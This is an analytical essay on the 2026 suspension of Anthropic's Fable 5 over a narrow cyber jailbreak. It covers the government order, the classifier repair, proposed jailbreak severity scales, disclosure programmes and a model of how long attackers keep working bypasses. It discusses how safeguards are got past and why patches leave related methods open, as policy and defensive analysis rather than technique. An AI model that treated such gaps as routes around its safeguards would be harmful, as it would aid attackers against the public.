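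On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department oversees export controls. Fortune reports that the letter required Anthropic to get government approval before offering Fable 5 or its less restricted version, Mythos 5, to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Since the company couldn't check its users' nationality, it withdrew both models for everyone and kept its older ones available.

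### Whether a narrow jailbreak justifies a recall

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. The premise about jailbreaks is sound, since by the end of 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks, which are worse than narrow ones, in every system it had tested.

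Anthropic also considered this jailbreak harmless. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process based on technical facts. It said officials had offered only verbal evidence and that the letter did not explain the security concern.

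Officials interpreted the same finding differently, maintaining that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Sacks added that a company which had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon could hardly dismiss a jailbreak of it as unserious. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a senior official who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

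According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw. If his account is right, the government was requiring a company to fix any jailbreak it knows about or take the model down until it does, which is a narrower rule than the one Anthropic attacked. This rule would not halt the industry, but a company's model could be offline for much of the year if repairs took weeks and new jailbreaks kept appearing.

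The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a separate worry that an organisation in China had gained access to Mythos. An export control makes more sense as a response to that worry than to a jailbreak, which an American can use as easily as a foreigner. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how officials would treat a narrow jailbreak on its own.

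Many security specialists agreed with Anthropic about the risk. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. The letter said the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. About 100 people had signed by 15 June, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 a day later. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research.

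The signatories know the field, but they also stood to lose a tool they wanted. And even if Amazon's examples were minor, the same method might have found worse flaws in other code.

### The repair and the return

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and tested weaker models on the same tasks. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit.

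Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake in the answer. They are good evidence that Amazon's report contained nothing an attacker couldn't get elsewhere, but much weaker evidence about the method itself. An older model may match Fable 5 on easy flaws and fall far behind on hard ones, so a worried official would most need to know what the method produces on difficult code. Anthropic says the method exposed no capabilities unique to its Mythos-class models, but its published results cover only the flaws in the report.

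Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour that Amazon had described, and says it stops the technique in over 99% of cases. If exactly one attempt in a hundred got through, and attempts were independent, an attacker would need 69 tries for a better than even chance of success. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Sixty-nine similar requests from one account would also be easy to spot in the logs.

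Anthropic made the model worse for programmers in order to block behaviour that it considered routine defensive work. The model's safeguards now blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and users had already complained about the existing safety margin. The change makes sense as a way to get the model back, but on Anthropic's own account of the risk it added little security.

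The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) attributes the phrase to CAISI, but it comes from Anthropic's summary. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had sent the letter, so its approval of the original safeguards would be a significant concession, though Anthropic's summary is weaker evidence of that approval than a statement from CAISI would be.

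The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days after Anthropic withdrew it. Later that month, FAR.AI's leaderboard tests found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but they did not look for narrow ones.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic and the government had argued about how serious the jailbreak was without an agreed way to measure it. For about two decades, software companies have rated the severity of flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which helps them decide which to fix first. In July Anthropic published a draft of an equivalent system for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It had been working on the system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

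The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools or weaker models do as well | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
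| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or easy enough to find that it might as well be |

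The sum of the four scores sets a jailbreak's initial level, according to SecurityBrief UK. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores would have been. Reviewers can raise the initial level but not lower it.

Reviewers sometimes need to raise a jailbreak's level because adding up its scores can underrate one that scores highly on only one of the four criteria. For example, a jailbreak might work only once, be hard to use and be known to one researcher, but reveal an unknown critical flaw in software that half the world runs. The draft lets reviewers raise the level when a single output is that severe, when no quick repair exists, or when the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with others.

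Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when the example assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbroken model that finds the same flaw today provides no capability gain, because every scanner already detects it.

Anthropic and the officials disagreed about capability gain, and the score for Amazon's finding, which took Fable 5 off the market, would depend heavily on it. The finding would score CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests are right and the method gave attackers nothing that weaker models wouldn't. It could score near the top if the officials were right that the method unlocked dangerous capabilities. With the scale, the two sides would have known what to measure, but they would still have needed someone they both trusted to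 measure it.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its own framework in November 2026. Tom's Hardware calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft and notes that Anthropic is a founding member, but found no confirmation that the company helped write the Forum's framework. The four criteria are nearly the same under slightly different names, and the Forum also ignores what attackers could already do without the jailbreak.

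The Forum and Anthropic's draft combine scores differently. The Forum scores each of four criteria from zero to three. Capability gain and scope make up severity, ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up likelihood, and the two combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling for the rest, so an easily copied jailbreak cannot score highly if it gives attackers little. In Anthropic's draft, a gain of zero ends the scoring, but a small gain with high scores on the other criteria can still produce a high total.

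The capability scales also differ at the top. The Forum gives its top score, a three, when the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would without safeguards, while Anthropic reserves its top score for expert-level help. A complete jailbreak of a mediocre model might therefore score higher with the Forum, provided the model still offered something that other tools didn't.

Tom's Hardware gives the example of knocking a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Criminals already sell this as a service, so a jailbreak that helps with an ordinary flood would score zero, while one that produced a much more effective attack would score higher. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can be harmful. A company should still deal with it through its usual policies.

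The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime. Kumari reports that the Forum also planned to try version 1.0 on different jailbreaks.

### What the scales leave out

Under both schemes, a jailbreak's score can fall while the jailbreak stays the same. This is deliberate, and it makes sense for a developer deciding what to repair first. The Frontier Model Forum notes in a separate report that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice. But the comparison includes other AI models, some of which have weak safeguards. If one company releases a powerful model that anyone can jailbreak for $58, the measured severity of every other company's jailbreaks goes down. Each company can then truthfully say that its own failure added little, even though the public is in more danger than before.

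Small improvements between models cause a similar problem. If each of five successive models helped an attacker slightly more than the one before, a jailbreak of each would get a low score for capability gain. The fifth would score much higher if it were compared with the tools that existed before the first. Recording the baseline beside every score would at least make this visible.

Another scale avoids the moving baseline by ignoring uplift altogether. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a company that runs a bug bounty for AI models, uses the formula

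score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

V is the share of AI companies affected, M the share of models affected, R the share of subjects to which the technique can be adapted, and F the average fidelity of the answers. A jailbreak that affects three companies out of five, seven models out of ten and two subjects out of three, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95. The score doesn't fall just because other tools improve. A jailbreak scores 3.65 if it works on one company out of five and one model out of ten, can't be adapted to any other subject and gives perfect answers, even if those answers are in every textbook. The formula is useful for measuring how widely safeguards have failed, but it is a poor guide to how worried anyone should be.

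Anthropic's draft and the Forum's framework cover only cyberattacks, so a jailbreak that helped someone make a biological weapon would have no score on either. Fraud and scams without malware also fall outside Anthropic's cyber classifiers. Extending the scales to biology would be difficult, because capability gain is much harder to test there. Anthropic could check within days whether older models found the same flaws in the same code, but nobody can safely run a similar check on whether an older model's advice would produce a working pathogen, and a wrong guess would do far more harm. Software maintainers can also patch a published flaw, which makes knowledge of it less valuable to attackers over time, while a recipe for a pathogen stays useful.

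### Who does the rating

The company whose safeguard failed is usually the first to judge how serious the failure is. It has the logs and the unguarded model, so it can check things that outsiders cannot, but it also has the most to gain from finding that the failure was minor.

Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced that they had got past its restrictions, and published screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company examined the examples and dismissed them, because some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and the others contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic said a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack.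 In its view, Pliny had only talked the model out of its refusals, and the separate classifiers still worked.

All of this may well be correct, and the point about classifiers follows from how the layers work. But Anthropic chose the definition, examined the evidence and announced the conclusion. Readers could see Pliny's screenshots but not the logs that would show which model had produced the text in them.

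The Frontier Model Forum, which describes itself as an industry-supported non-profit, is only a partial check on developers. It lists six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These competitors have some reason to check each other's claims, but all six would benefit from a standard that makes recalls rare. The list does not include SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the easiest model to break on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

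Government testers are the obvious alternative. After the suspension, Anthropic promised to give US agencies earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, tell them about significant jailbreaks, and share repaired safeguards for independent testing. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models. Such tests could supply the missing independent measure of capability gain, since an agency that has tested several models knows roughly what each can do. Their weakness is that a company can decline to take part.

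### Finding jailbreaks and tracing their use

Developers need to know about a jailbreak before they can fix it. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it opened a HackerOne programme where researchers can report possible cyber jailbreaks. It also began setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that criminals are already using to cripple power grids or banks, it promised to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirmed the severity. A jailbreak rated too low would therefore wait longer for protections.

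Jailbreak reporting is less well organised than vulnerability reporting for ordinary software. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, whose staff find jailbreaks professionally, so he has both firsthand knowledge of the problem and a stake in its solution. Amazon's report gives some support to the argument, because its finding led to a dispute between Anthropic and the White House even though Amazon is one of Anthropic's closest security partners.

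A bug bounty also misses the people with the most reason to stay silent. Researchers gain credit, and sometimes money, by reporting a method, but an attacker who reports one can no longer use it.

Once a developer knows how a jailbreak works, it can search stored conversations for anyone else who used it and close their accounts. Anthropic said in June that it keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly for research into jailbreaks. After Pliny's claim, it reviewed recent usage and reported no sign that anybody had got around the safeguards to produce dangerous content. Fable 5 had been public for only days, so the 30-day window covered all of its public use. If somebody had been using a method undetected since spring, a search in autumn would reach only the most recent month.

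### Why a patch leaves related methods open

Developers can't fix a jailbreak the way they fix ordinary software. If a program fails because one line of code is wrong, a programmer can correct the line and stop every attack that depended on it. A classifier has no single line to correct, so developers retrain it on examples of the jailbreak, which makes it more likely to flag similar requests. An attacker can then look for a version that resembles the examples less and still gets the same help.

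The developer could train on a wider range of variations, but this would also block some legitimate requests. Amazon's method makes this problem difficult to avoid because programmers have to find a flaw before they can repair it, so a classifier that blocked every request of this general kind would also block software repair. Anthropic's new classifier went partway toward such broad blocking, which is probably why it flagged so much ordinary coding.

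In September Anthropic loosened its rule on source code with Fable 5.1, which gave everyone much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get in June. Writing exploits was still forbidden. The lasting fix for part of the problem was therefore a change in what the company considered worth blocking.

Anthropic's figure of over 99% applies to the specific technique in Amazon's report and may not hold for related ones. Retraining may also help against those, because Anthropic's first usable classifiers stopped most automated jailbreaks of kinds that their training had not covered. But people who attacked the same generation of classifiers still found universal jailbreaks.

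OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6 is closer to repair under pressure. Its fixes completely stopped one known jailbreak in a test, but the UK AI Security Institute still expected to find more jailbreaks like those it had reported. Neither company's results isolate the effect of retraining within hours on a handful of new examples. They do suggest that retraining works well against copies of a known method, but much less well against someone willing to look for a new one.

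Both the speed of a repair and its reach affect how long an attacker has a working method. Suppose the attacker needs d days to find a new jailbreak whenever the developer blocks the old one, and the developer needs r days to notice and block each new one. The share of the time in which the attacker has a working jailbreak is

r / (d + r)

If an attacker needs three days to find a working attack and the developer needs two weeks to fix it, the attacker has a working attack about 82% of the time. Retraining within a day, as in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, cuts this to 25%. If each one-day repair also blocked similar attacks, so that the attacker needed 30 days to find a new one, the share would fall to about 3%.

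The estimate for r is the less certain of the two. Retraining may take a day, but the relevant period begins when the attacker first uses the method, and a careful attacker who uses it rarely and tells nobody could keep it working for months.
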